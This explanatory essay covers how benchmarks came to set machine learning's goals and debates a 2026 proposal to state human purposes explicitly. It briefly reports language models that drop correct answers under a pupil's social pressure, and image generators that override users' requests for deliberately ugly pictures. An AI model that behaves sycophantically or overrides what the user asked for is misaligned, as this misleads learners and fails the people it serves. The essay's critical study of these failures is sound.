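# Explicit models of human purpose as a guide for machine learning research

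## How machine learning research gets its goals

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program, called a model, learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such systems now recommend videos, transcribe speech and answer questions. The field's research agenda is the set of questions that researchers, laboratories and funders choose to work on, along with their standards of success. In much of the field, those standards are scores on shared tests. *Machine Learning Research Should Be Guided by Explicit, Pluralistic Models*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that researchers should start instead from models of human purpose, meaning stated accounts of which human ends a line of research should serve, open to criticism and revision. Judging that proposal requires knowing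 where research goals come from now.

### From training objective to grant

The smallest goal in machine learning is the objective of a single training run, a formula that turns a model's errors into a number. Training adjusts the model to lower that number. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives an early example, the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It read an image of 20 by 20 pixels and computed a weighted sum of the readings. It put the image in one class if the sum was positive and in a second class if not, and it corrected its weights a little after each wrong answer. Large language models begin with an equally plain objective, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A reader could not tell from either formula what the system is for.

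A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides it into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models. MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, has all four. The problem is to identify the digit in an image. The usual version has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and the metric is accuracy. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his website for several years. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces the February 1999 leaderboard, where test error ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network.

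The split between training and test data gives the score its meaning. On a test set of n examples, a model f has the error

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer on example i, yᵢ is the correct answer and ℓ is the penalty for any difference between them. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong digit, 70 mistakes in 10,000 images make an error of 0.7%. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together allow this figure to stand for the error on new images: the test data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them. These conditions support a claim about more digits of the same kind. They do not support the claim that a better score means progress in machine vision, which needs further argument.

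The model with the best score on a benchmark is called the "state of the art", and the label matters for careers. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based on 45 interviews, archives and a count of about 90,000 papers, reports that state-of-the-art results gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for publication at the major venues. In the programme where benchmarking took hold, grants were also supposed to go to whoever had the best score.

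### One task, from funder to published score

That programme belonged to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the main American funder of early AI. From the 1960s DARPA had given large sums to a few leading researchers with few conditions, beginning with 2.2 million dollars to MIT in 1963. Its managers often could not assess the work. According to an official history that Koch and Peterson quote, they watched how nervous the speakers seemed and how other grant holders reacted. By the mid-1980s sponsors had grown wary of a field that promised more than it delivered. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest in which researchers would compete for the highest accuracy on recordings new to their systems and would all have to share their methods.

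The arrangement became known as the common task framework. Competitors work on the same problem with the same training data, and are scored on data withheld from them. Accounts of its origin differ. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives much of the credit to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA, while Freiesleben and Zezulka trace many of the principles to a 1959 doctoral thesis. The motive is less disputed. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that Wayne restarted funding by emphasising evaluation, and that no other kind of programme could have got funding in America at the time.

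DARPA wanted machines that could recognise continuous speech, and the first test took place in March 1987. The task used to represent this goal, called Resource Management, consisted of sentences read aloud from a vocabulary of about a thousand words, many of them naval. BBN, a research contractor, wrote the sentences, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. BBN also listed specifying the database among its project's tasks, so a competitor helped design the test.

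Pallett (1987) set out the National Bureau of Standards' rules in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. About half of the recordings were for developing systems and the rest for testing. The original plan was to test each type of system on 1,200 recorded sentences, but in January 1987 the participants agreed that 100 would be enough, given the processing time and the performance they expected. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and neither added nor dropped one. A separate score for single words counted every word equally, whether or not the meaning of an order depended on it.

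Koch and Peterson describe the first contest, in 1987, as a narrow win for BBN's statistical system over a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University, but the small margin proves little because the two systems were mostly tested under different conditions. According to Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers, and Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers. The two sites could also use different scoring software. Only the "live" part of the test, in which the same visitors went to both laboratories and spoke into a microphone, came close to a like-for-like comparison. Standard scoring software arrived in October 1987, and in June 1988 the organisers set a single test of 300 sentences for both types of system. Koch and Peterson write that the statistical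 approach won decisively that year.

They also dropped the live test that June, although it was the part of the evaluation that most resembled a person using the machine. It had needed special equipment and site visits, and in March 1987 the machines had processed only three to five of the thirty sentences in half an hour of interactive use. Live and recorded speakers had given comparable results, so the accuracy figures were probably almost as informative without the live test.

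In April 1988, Kubala, Chow and colleagues reported in *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system* that BBN's system got 1.4% of words wrong under one of three artificial grammars, which restrict the word sequences a system has to consider. The system had trained on 28 minutes of speech from each of the eight people whose voices it then transcribed. The grammar made a very large difference. For the October 1987 tests, Pallett takes about 96% of words correct as typical of the best results, and about 20% as typical of results with no grammar. DARPA's wish for machines that recognise speech had become an error rate for known voices, a small vocabulary and a stated grammar.

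### How the common task spread

Even so, the scores settled a years-long argument between rule-based and statistical researchers. They also changed how researchers worked each day. *Datasets* quotes the linguist Kenneth Church's recollection that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour". He called this hill climbing, which means making a small change, keeping it if the score improves, and repeating the process.

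Contests of this type spread to text search and computer vision, and companies began running them too. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of how its subscribers would rate films. It released about 100 million ratings and kept some three million secret, half for a running leaderboard and half to decide the winner. More than 5,000 teams took part. Netflix's commercial need became part of a research agenda, because the contest contributed to years of academic interest in the underlying mathematical problem of filling in the missing entries of a large table.

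ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in an annual competition from 2010 to 2017, had a larger effect. The version researchers usually mean has 1,000 categories, of which 118 are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). According to *Datasets*, the reasons for this exact selection are not entirely clear, though vision researchers at the time wanted to make progress on distinguishing many similar classes. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on graphics chips, won with an error more than 10% lower than any competitor's. By Koch and Peterson's count, papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013 while work on rival methods stagnated.

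Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture, a field devoted to a single approach and a single value, predictive accuracy. They also credit benchmarking with much of the field's speed. Their publication counts show when the change happened but are not enough to establish how much of it was due to benchmarks, since cheap parallel computing and very large datasets arrived in the same years. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint, describes how benchmarks and large neural networks reinforced each other: benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which the networks excelled, and the networks' opacity made them harder to judge in other ways.

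### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they want. Word accuracy was a proxy for useful speech recognition, and ImageNet accuracy has been one for progress in image classification. The ICML position paper names two more, engagement (how much people use a product) and preference satisfaction (how fully people get what they choose or say they want). Researchers can hardly avoid using proxies, because what they want is often slow, expensive or impossible to observe directly.

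The danger has a name, Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks something good tends to stop tracking it once people compete to raise the measure. Suppose that a video service shows each viewer ten videos a day and wants the time to be well spent, but records only the minutes. Dull videos hold a viewer for 1 minute and are worth 0 points to them on reflection. Useful ones hold them for 6 minutes and are worth 3 points. Bait holds them for 9 minutes and costs them 1 point. The engineers compare three versions of the service:

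| Version | Videos shown | Minutes (proxy) | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 dull, 2 useful | 20 | 6 |
| B | 2 dull, 8 useful | 50 | 24 |
| C | 2 useful, 8 bait | 84 | −2 |

Minutes and value rise together from version A to version B, so an engineer who had seen only these two would have good reason to trust minutes as a proxy. From B to C, minutes rise by two thirds but value falls below zero. A team that promotes whichever version has the most minutes will choose C, and won't notice the problem unless somebody measures value.

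Benchmarks face the same pressure when researchers keep using the same test data. Pallett's 1987 rules forbade tuning a system on the test sentences but allowed repeated runs to compare grammars and algorithms, and he conceded that such extensive use amounted to training on the test. Researchers disagree about how often this spoils a benchmark in practice. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts Goodhart's warning, but reports that the ranking of models on ImageNet carried over well to other datasets.

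### Two things called pluralism

Developers of language models also use a proxy built from people's choices. In learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model that assigns each answer a number, the reward, so that a wider gap between two rewards means a higher chance that people prefer the higher-reward answer. In the usual formula, a gap of 1 means a chance of about 73%. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with a high reward.

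A single reward has to combine the different ways an answer can be good and the judgments of people who disagree. People use the word "pluralism" for both problems, but they are different. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that can't be reduced to one. These values can conflict even when only one person is judging. For example, a teacher choosing a reading program may care about both how fast a child learns and whether the child comes to enjoy books, and may find that the programs that do best on speed do worst on enjoyment.

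The other problem is that people want different things. Suppose half of the parents at a school care only about speed and the other half only about enjoyment. No parent is torn, but the school still has to choose. Philosophers call such differences reasonable disagreement when they last among informed people who argue in good faith. A vote would settle the matter for the school, fairly or not, but it would not help the teacher, who doesn't know how to vote. A research agenda can face both problems at once, and solving one may not solve the other.

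### The purpose of a programme and the goal of a system

The goal of a single system differs from the purpose of the research programme that produces it. The goal of BBN's system was to transcribe recorded speech correctly. DARPA's purpose was to obtain speech technology with military and commercial uses and to get a return on its money. A system can reach its goal in a programme that should never have started, or miss its goal and still serve the programme. Carnegie Mellon's rule-based recogniser served its programme this way, because researchers learned from its defeats which approach to drop. AI alignment researchers mostly study whether a given system does what people intend. A programme's purpose concerns the earlier question of which systems are worth building at all.

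Benchmarks tend to set goals for machine learning research without anyone having asked what those goals should be. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) says that benchmarks "explicitly or implicitly" define the goals that models need to achieve. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that choosing which tasks matter enough to include in a benchmark is an ethical choice, and that a value-neutral benchmark is neither possible nor desirable. On this view, the common task framework let funders and dataset builders settle questions of purpose, often without saying so.

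Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, think that the unstated goals in benchmarks have become a more serious problem. For most of its history, they write, the field asked whether machines can behave intelligently, and now it increasingly asks whether they can do so while remaining aligned, interpretable, safe and governable. The task itself does not define success on the second question, so people have to work that out by deliberation. Lotfi and colleagues propose more varied evaluation and protected room for work that fits no benchmark, but they stop short of asking researchers to declare a purpose. One can therefore accept that benchmarks carry unstated goals and still doubt that stating them would improve matters. The remaining disagreement is over whether research should start from a stated purpose or does better when nobody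 has to settle on one in advance.

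## The case for stating human purposes explicitly

The ICML programme lists Utsav Gupta as the sole author of the position paper on models of human purpose. This account follows the paper's abstract, which contains two observations about machine learning, a recommendation drawn from them, and practices that would put it into effect.

### Two observations and a conclusion

Gupta begins with the claim that machine learning systems increasingly shape attention, work, education and social life. The choice of what to build therefore affects people who have no part in the research. The size of the effect depends on the project. A change to a recommendation system can alter what millions of people watch in the same week. A proof that some training method converges affects daily life only through other people's later work, if at all.

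Gupta also observes that researchers often treat the question "what is this for?" as external to their work and rely on accuracy, engagement or preference satisfaction instead. Consistent with this, in *Multi-Agent Explainability Needs Contracts Before Methods* (2026), Kim, Huh and Vosoughi analysed 2,381 papers on multi-agent systems (several programs acting in a shared environment) from leading venues between 2021 and 2025, and found that 65% did not specify any stakeholders, the people with an interest in how the system behaves. The figure probably overstates the neglect, because they were looking for what an explanation of a deployed system would need, and a theoretical paper may not concern one. By contrast, *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (2025), which classifies papers on language technology by how they connect their results to purposes and users, counts openly theoretical inquiry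 as a clear framing. It classes a paper as vague only if the paper leaves out its use, users or goals, or contradicts itself about them.

Gupta concludes from these observations that explicit, pluralistic models of human purpose should guide the field. The argument also requires that proxies miss what people want often enough to matter, and that stating the purpose helps somebody notice or correct the miss.

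Medicine gives good support for the claim about proxies. In *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write that many clinical AI systems with high accuracy on past records have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have brought real clinical benefit. Medicine gives weaker support for writing purposes down, because nobody building a diagnostic tool doubts that it is for the good of patients. The field lacked a test of whether its tools served that purpose, and Zhang and colleagues ask for policy changes and for prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the start of use. Stating a purpose explicitly is more useful where people would disagree about it, as they would for a video feed, a companion program or a tutor.

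Gupta states the purpose as supporting people's capacity to pursue meaningful, self-chosen life projects with agency. A life project is a long-term undertaking that a person has chosen and that shapes their life, such as learning a trade, raising a child or keeping a language alive. Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims and act on them effectively. The test for a line of research is whether it leaves people better able to choose such projects and carry them through. Because the definition doesn't rank one project above another, a single statement of purpose may be able to serve people who live very differently.

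Gupta's definition still commits to particular values, and some people will reject it. A feed that holds a viewer's attention without helping with anything the viewer is trying to do would fail Gupta's test, even if the viewer picks it every time. A technology that makes people happier but more passive might also fail. Someone who thinks a good life consists mainly of pleasure or of keeping to an inherited role has reason to object to the words "self-chosen". The definition's two values can also conflict within one life, because a person may gain options and find less meaning in any of them.

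### Writing the purpose down

The first of Gupta's three practices is purpose articulation. Researchers would write a structured Purpose Statement that specifies the intended beneficiaries, the mechanisms by which the work is supposed to help, and the falsifiable failure modes. A failure mode is falsifiable if evidence could settle whether it had occurred, so that a bad result counts against the project's claim.

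A project that doesn't name its beneficiaries tends to serve a default user. In *Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) analysed 778 real instances of assistance to blind and visually impaired people. They trace the software's failures to a persistent mismatch between what it could do and what these users needed, and argue that most designers and evaluators had implicitly assumed a sighted user.

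Developers who tune a language model on people's preferences are likely to make it agreeable, but a good tutor for secondary-school pupils often has to disagree. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces a test called EduFrameTrap, which covers six subjects and varies how confident the pupil sounds and what kind of pressure the pupil applies. For example, the pupil may appeal to authority ("my notes say I'm right") or ask to be spared embarrassment. GPT-5.2 retreated from a correct position more often under these two kinds of pressure than when the context of the question shifted, while a Claude model also tended to retreat when the context shifted. The study covers only two models, its two judges sometimes disagreed about whether a reply had failed, and it doesn't show how much a pupil would learn from either model. Even so, it identifies a specific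 way a tutor could please its users while teaching them badly, which is to abandon a correct answer under social pressure.

The statement below is an illustration written for this example, and no part of it comes from Gupta's paper.

| Part | Sample Purpose Statement for a mathematics tutor |
|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Pupils aged 14 to 16 who are behind in mathematics and want to keep open the courses and trades that require it. We make no claim about pupils who are already ahead. |
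| Mechanism | The tutor asks for an attempt before it helps, points to the first wrong step, and shortens its hints as the pupil improves. Pupils learn to find their own mistakes and come to need the tutor less. |
| Failure mode | Pupils solve more problems with the tutor but learn little or nothing beyond what ordinary practice would have taught them. We will assign classes at random to the tutor or to equal time with a textbook and answer key. Four weeks after access ends, all pupils will sit the same test without help. We will withdraw our claim if the 95% confidence interval for the tutor group's advantage lies wholly below 0.10 standard deviations. |

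A standard deviation measures how widely the pupils' scores spread. An advantage of 0.10 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile, a small gain but a useful one if the tutor is cheap. The confidence interval runs from the estimated advantage minus 1.96 standard errors to the estimate plus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose that the trial is large enough to give a standard error of 0.05:

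- An estimate of −0.02 gives an interval from −0.12 to 0.08. All of it lies below 0.10, so the researchers have to withdraw the claim.
- An estimate of 0.05 gives an interval from −0.05 to 0.15. The trial has settled nothing, and the researchers need a larger one.
- An estimate of 0.22 gives an interval from 0.12 to 0.32, which rules out this failure at the chosen threshold.

A looser version, "some pupils may come to rely too heavily on the tutor", would be consistent with all three results. The strict version also makes explicit a value judgment that usually goes unstated, because somebody had to decide that 0.10 was the smallest improvement worth the pupils' time. A teacher who thinks the figure is too low can say so before the trial starts.

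The strict version is also incomplete, because it tests only whether pupils can do mathematics alone, which is one part of agency. A pupil could pass and still have no idea what to do with the skill, or have worked through every exercise only because a parent insisted.

### Measuring effects and revising the purpose

Gupta's second practice, purpose evaluation, is meant to capture some of what such a test misses. Researchers would measure effects on agency and meaning alongside task performance and harm. They would still benchmark the tutor on solving problems correctly and avoiding abusive or dangerous replies. They would add the unaided test and measures of whether pupils can set a goal and work towards it, and whether they have come to connect the subject with anything they care about.

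These results can conflict. A version of the tutor that drills pupils hard might produce the best scores on the unaided test but leave many of them hating mathematics. Purpose evaluation would include that conflict in the results section, where it would probably not appear today, but would not determine which version to release. Gupta counts feasibility and the validity of such measurements among the serious objections to the proposal.

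The third practice, purpose governance, concerns who gets to change the purpose. Frameworks of purpose would change through transparent, participatory processes to reduce unaccountable value-setting, in which a few people decide what counts as success for many others without answering to them. For the tutor, this could mean that pupils, parents and teachers have a recognised way to object that the project serves examinations more than pupils, and that the researchers publish how they responded.

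*Benchmarks for Vision–Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026) provides a small precedent for participation. Twelve participants from seven community organisations in Montreal annotated 100 street scenes along 30 dimensions, some factual and some matters of appraisal. Mushkani argues that where the results are to inform how a city is run, the list of labels and the scoring rule should themselves be open to negotiation, and disagreement among annotators should be reported as a finding. Setting a purpose for a whole research field raises harder questions of representation than negotiating a list of labels for one city, and Gupta names ideological capture as a risk of the proposal.

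Purpose Statements, evaluation and governance depend on one another. Without evaluation, nobody checks whether the research fulfils its Purpose Statement. Evaluation in turn needs governance, because otherwise whoever writes the test for "meaning" has a good deal of power over everyone who has to pass it.

### Technical work and the people who could ask for it

Gupta says that the framing makes four technical research directions concrete, one of which is designing objectives beyond preference satisfaction. Image generators show part of the problem, because a general standard of taste can override the user's aim. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked generators for deliberately ugly or low-quality pictures, of the kind an artist might want for a critical work. The generators often returned conventionally beautiful ones. The reward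 models, which score outputs during tuning, gave unattractive images lower scores even when they matched the request perfectly.

That result supports a narrower conclusion than Gupta's. A developer could repair the generator just by satisfying the individual user's preference better. The tutoring case is harder because a pupil who asks for the answer does prefer to get it, but also wants to pass the course. An objective beyond preference satisfaction would have to give weight to passing the course, and the developer would need a defensible way to know that this aim is the pupil's and not the developer's own.

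A second direction is benchmarks for agency and meaning, which would supply the measurements that purpose evaluation needs. Another is pluralistic system behaviour. A tutor, for example, might give different help to a pupil preparing for an apprenticeship and a pupil who enjoys proofs, without treating either kind of help as an exception to the standard service. The remaining direction, institution-aware alignment, presumably starts from the fact that a system works inside a school, firm or public agency with its own rules and incentives. If the school judges teachers by this term's marks, a tutor that makes pupils struggle usefully may lose out to one that raises marks quickly, even if the first tutor's designers understood the pupils well.

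Gupta makes separate recommendations to researchers, benchmark creators, conference organisers and funders, which makes sense because each group controls a different part of the process. In the tutoring example, researchers can write the statement and run the trial. Benchmark creators can add an unaided test to a leaderboard that otherwise ranks tutors by the quality of their explanations. Conference organisers can ask reviewers to read the statement, and funders can pay for the four-week wait. A researcher who does all this alone faces extra cost and delay, and may still lose a conference place to someone who reported a higher score on an existing test.

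### Allies who would choose other purposes

Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made a similar complaint at the same conference before the current systems existed, in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012). She surveyed about 150 papers from the previous year's meeting and found that only one interpreted its results in the context of the field its data came from. She pointed out that an accuracy adequate for classifying irises can be far too low for deciding which mushrooms to eat. She proposed six "impact challenges", among them $100 million saved through better decisions, a life saved by a diagnosis or intervention that a system recommended, and a 10% improvement in a country's Human Development Index. These targets are easier to check than agency or meaning. Few people dispute them, so she had less need to ask who should choose them.

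*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) makes a version of this argument within explainable AI (XAI), the subfield that develops ways to give people reasons for a model's outputs. It calls the idea of a purpose-free explanation the most important misconception in XAI work. It argues that an explanation's purpose should guide how researchers construct a technique, when people use it and how they interpret the result. A patient deciding on surgery and an engineer looking for a bug need different explanations from the same model.

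*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) bases a design method on explicit human purposes. It sorts the purposes of human understanding into four groups (reflective agency, effective action, collective governance and epistemic value), derives from them what people need to understand, and uses those requirements to guide the choice among design patterns. One pattern presents shared evidence in different views for different audiences. Another divides expertise among several people and tests whether they can hand over to each other. The paper evaluates the method on two hypothetical cases, an energy technology discovered by AI and public investment decisions made with AI support. These cases show that stated purposes can constrain a design on paper, but not that the resulting systems serve people better.

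Hartman and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Responsible, Application-Driven (RAD) AI Research*, would take purposes from the places where people use the systems. They propose staged testbeds, a community of practice and methods that adapt to the needs and values of the communities served. A school district, for example, could say what it wants from an AI tutor without a general theory of life projects. But this approach would give little guidance to research that has no application yet, which includes much of machine learning.

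Other allies object to a particular goal that the field has drifted into. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal of AI Research* (2025), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues, criticizes the goal of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The paper describes six traps. People who use the term appear to agree on a goal when they do not (the illusion of consensus). The concept's vagueness worsens existing bad scientific habits. The goal looks purely technical, which hides the values in it. Incentives and luck can establish a goal that has little merit (the goal lottery). The promise of generality lets researchers put off decisions about what a system should do, which builds up "generality debt". Many communities and disciplines have no say in setting the goal.

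Most of this critique holds regardless of how close such a system is, because a program that could do any intellectual task would still leave open which tasks people should give it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, a plurality of them and wider inclusion in choosing them. They overlap with Gupta on pluralism and participation, but offer no single account of human purpose to replace AGI. They might reasonably worry that "supporting self-chosen life projects" is general enough to create a debt of its own. The sample statement for the tutor avoids that problem only because it names particular pupils and a particular test.

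A second group criticises the field's focus on automation. In *AI for Just Work* (2025), Weina Jin, Nicholas Vincent and Ghassan Hamarneh complain that the field discusses how to develop AI far more than why. They describe the prevailing vision as a monoculture centred on replacing humans and raising productivity. They propose an alternative based on justice at work and apply it to medical image synthesis. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo reach a related conclusion from labour markets in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020). AI can automate tasks that people now do or create new tasks in which people are productive, and they argue that developers have favoured automation too much, harming wages, equality and even productivity growth. They measure success mostly in economic terms, so they would more readily than Gupta count a well-paid job that the worker finds pointless as a success.

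Two further position papers propose building a preference for helping people into the tests used to evaluate AI. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, write that the usual focus on autonomous superhuman performance implicitly makes replacing people the goal, and recommend scoring teams of humans and AI. *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025) calls such tests centaur evaluations and argues that they can assess helpfulness and interpretability directly, because they include a person for the AI to help. These evaluations would steer research toward helping people without requiring researchers to write a statement of purpose.

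The tutor example shows where this differs from Gupta's proposal. If a centaur evaluation scored pupil and tutor together on a set of algebra problems, a tutor that simply told the pupil each answer would get full marks. The evaluators could score the pupil alone a month later, but they would see the need for that only if they already knew that the tutor is meant to build the pupil's own competence, not to get algebra done. The joint score might be exactly right for an accountant using AI to meet a deadline.

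The word "alignment" can hide the same kind of difference. Jha, Švarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that the literature uses the word for distinct ideals, and that a realistic intervention can advance one while working against another. A PaperNotes summary lists the three ideals as task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance. If developers trained the tutor to follow a teacher's instructions to the letter, it would become more reliable, but perhaps also more likely to obey an instruction that would humiliate a pupil in front of the class. Jha and colleagues ask researchers to separate the high-level ideal from the proxy in their experiments, to describe possible harms and benefits more precisely, and to state the non-technical commitments behind their idea of alignment. If they are right, someone reading a Purpose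 Statement that promised only "an aligned tutor" would not know which ideal the developers had in mind.

Some related proposals disagree with Gupta about what the aim should be. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims for human flourishing. Pursuing self-chosen projects often goes along with flourishing, but people can freely choose projects that do them no good, and in those cases the two aims require different systems. *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Human-Centered* (Perez-Ortiz, 2026) argues that designers should consider the long-term course of ecological and social systems together, with people as one part of them. A tool that helped every user pursue a chosen project could still fail by that standard if the projects together used too much energy or water.

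### What the case depends on

All of these arguments assume that research has goals even when nobody states them, and that some of those goals are worse than the ones people would choose on reflection. The history of benchmarks strongly supports the first assumption. The second is more convincing for engagement or automation than for transcribing speech, where people usually want a lower error rate.

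Gupta's version also needs a purpose specific enough to rule out some research and broad enough for people with different ideas of a good life to accept. Much of the wider case could stand without such a purpose. If "self-chosen life projects" proved too partisan, Wagstaff's challenges and the call for more specific goals would be unaffected, and a school could still write a statement for its tutor in its own terms.

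All the proposals for stating purposes fail if stating a purpose changes nothing. Gupta's central complaint is much the same as Wagstaff's fourteen years earlier. This is some evidence that asking researchers to think about impact achieves little by itself, and it may be why Gupta also addresses conference organizers and funders.

The case for stating a purpose at the start depends on researchers knowing enough about where their work will lead for that purpose to guide it well. They do for a tutor that will be in classrooms next year, but they may not for a new idea about how networks learn. Someone who dislikes benchmarks as much as Gupta does could therefore want a different remedy. In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes that the field value ideas for the patterns of behaviour they predict in modern models, and test them with experiments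 tailored to detect those patterns. This would require researchers to say what result would prove an idea wrong, but not whom the idea is for.

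## The case for benchmarks and free inquiry

Researchers who would rather not write a Purpose Statement can make two arguments. The first is that the rest of society should decide what machines are for, while researchers find out which methods work. The second is that nobody can decide what machines are for in advance, because many useful results come from work whose use no one foresaw. The first argument, which appeals to a division of labour, supports benchmarks. People often make the second argument alongside it, but unpredictability counts against benchmarks as well as Purpose Statements.

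### Cheap comparison between rivals

The statistician David Donoho made the case for benchmarking in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). Lotfi and colleagues want to limit the influence of benchmarks but call his case compelling. They describe what he calls "frictionless reproducibility" as a combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. With these, a student can download the data and code behind a published result, rerun it, change one part and learn whether the score goes up, without needing permission or a theory of intelligence. A rival who thinks her whole approach is mistaken can check her figure the same way. Without shared data and code, each would first have to rebuild the other's system, and they would probably argue about whether they had rebuilt it fairly.

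Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes benchmarking as a system in which researchers may do anything they like with the training data, and only the ranking on the test data counts. The case for benchmarks therefore depends on the ranking being trustworthy, which is a weaker requirement than trusting the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three colleagues collected new test images by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done best on the old images mostly did best on the new ones. This suggests that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores exaggerate how well they all work.

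The argument for a division of labour also holds that researchers have no special authority to choose how their work is used, whereas voters, courts and customers have at least some. The same speech recogniser can take down a doctor's notes or help the police listen to telephone calls, and its error rate is useful to know in both cases. A field with no official purpose gives ideologues less to capture, and Gupta concedes that an official purpose carries the risk of capture. Diaz-Rodriguez, who wants benchmarks to matter less, reports another argument for them. A researcher who designs a test for her own idea can unconsciously tune it to favour the explanation she prefers, and a strong result on somebody else's test is harder to manipulate.

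But society can only choose among systems that exist. If every contest in the 1990s had scored speech recognition on quiet recordings of known voices, a hospital that wanted to transcribe speech in a noisy ward would have had nothing to buy, and no law or vote could have changed that quickly. So the division of labour works only if the choice of benchmark doesn't rule out important uses. Its defenders usually express this by calling benchmarks neutral, which can mean that they favour no particular method or that they favour no particular social end. Critics have challenged both claims.

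### The reasons that influential papers gave

The most detailed evidence about the field's values is dated, because it stops in 2019. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and annotated more than 3,500 sentences, marking any property that a sentence treated as desirable in research. They also rated each paper on how well it connected its project to a societal need and how far it discussed possible harm.

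| How far the paper went | Societal need | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 68% | 98% |
| A mention without justification or discussion | 17% | 1% |
| Some justification of the need, or a discussion of the harm | 11% | 1% |
| Rigorous justification, or a deeper understanding of the harm | 4% | 0% |

The papers mostly expressed technical values. Performance appeared in 96% of them, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Pairs of annotators coded 40% of the papers twice and agreed substantially on the two scales, but only moderately on which values each paper expressed.

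These figures don't refute the division of labour. Someone who thinks society should decide on uses would expect technical papers to leave them out, just as a paper on a stronger steel alloy may not discuss bridges. Birhane and colleagues also sampled only the most cited papers, because those shape the field, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary ones. The figures do count against the view that researchers routinely weigh benefits and harms without needing a form to make them do it, since there is almost no trace of such weighing in the most cited papers.

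Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that researchers define values such as performance and efficiency in ways that tend to centralize power. This claim depends on their reading of particular passages, which a reader with different politics might interpret differently. Their count of author affiliations is easier to check. In it, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. The division of labour assumes that one group discovers methods and another decides what to do with them, but a company that employs the authors and sells the product does both.

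Nobody appears to have applied the original coding scheme to papers from after 2019. The closest later check is *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025), which covers 101,919 papers from 2014 to 2024. A language model extracted each paper's main research question from its title and abstract, and a classifier judged whether the question expressed an ethical value or a societal concern. About 12% did, with no clear trend over the decade. The figure was 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and 35% for teams that included a social scientist or humanist.

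The 12% counts papers about a societal question, so it is not comparable with any row in the table above. A paper on faster training could be well connected to a societal need without being about one. The sample covered artificial intelligence, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society, but not machine learning as a separate category. Still, it gives no sign that the field as a whole has turned towards questions of purpose, even though public argument about AI grew greatly in those years.

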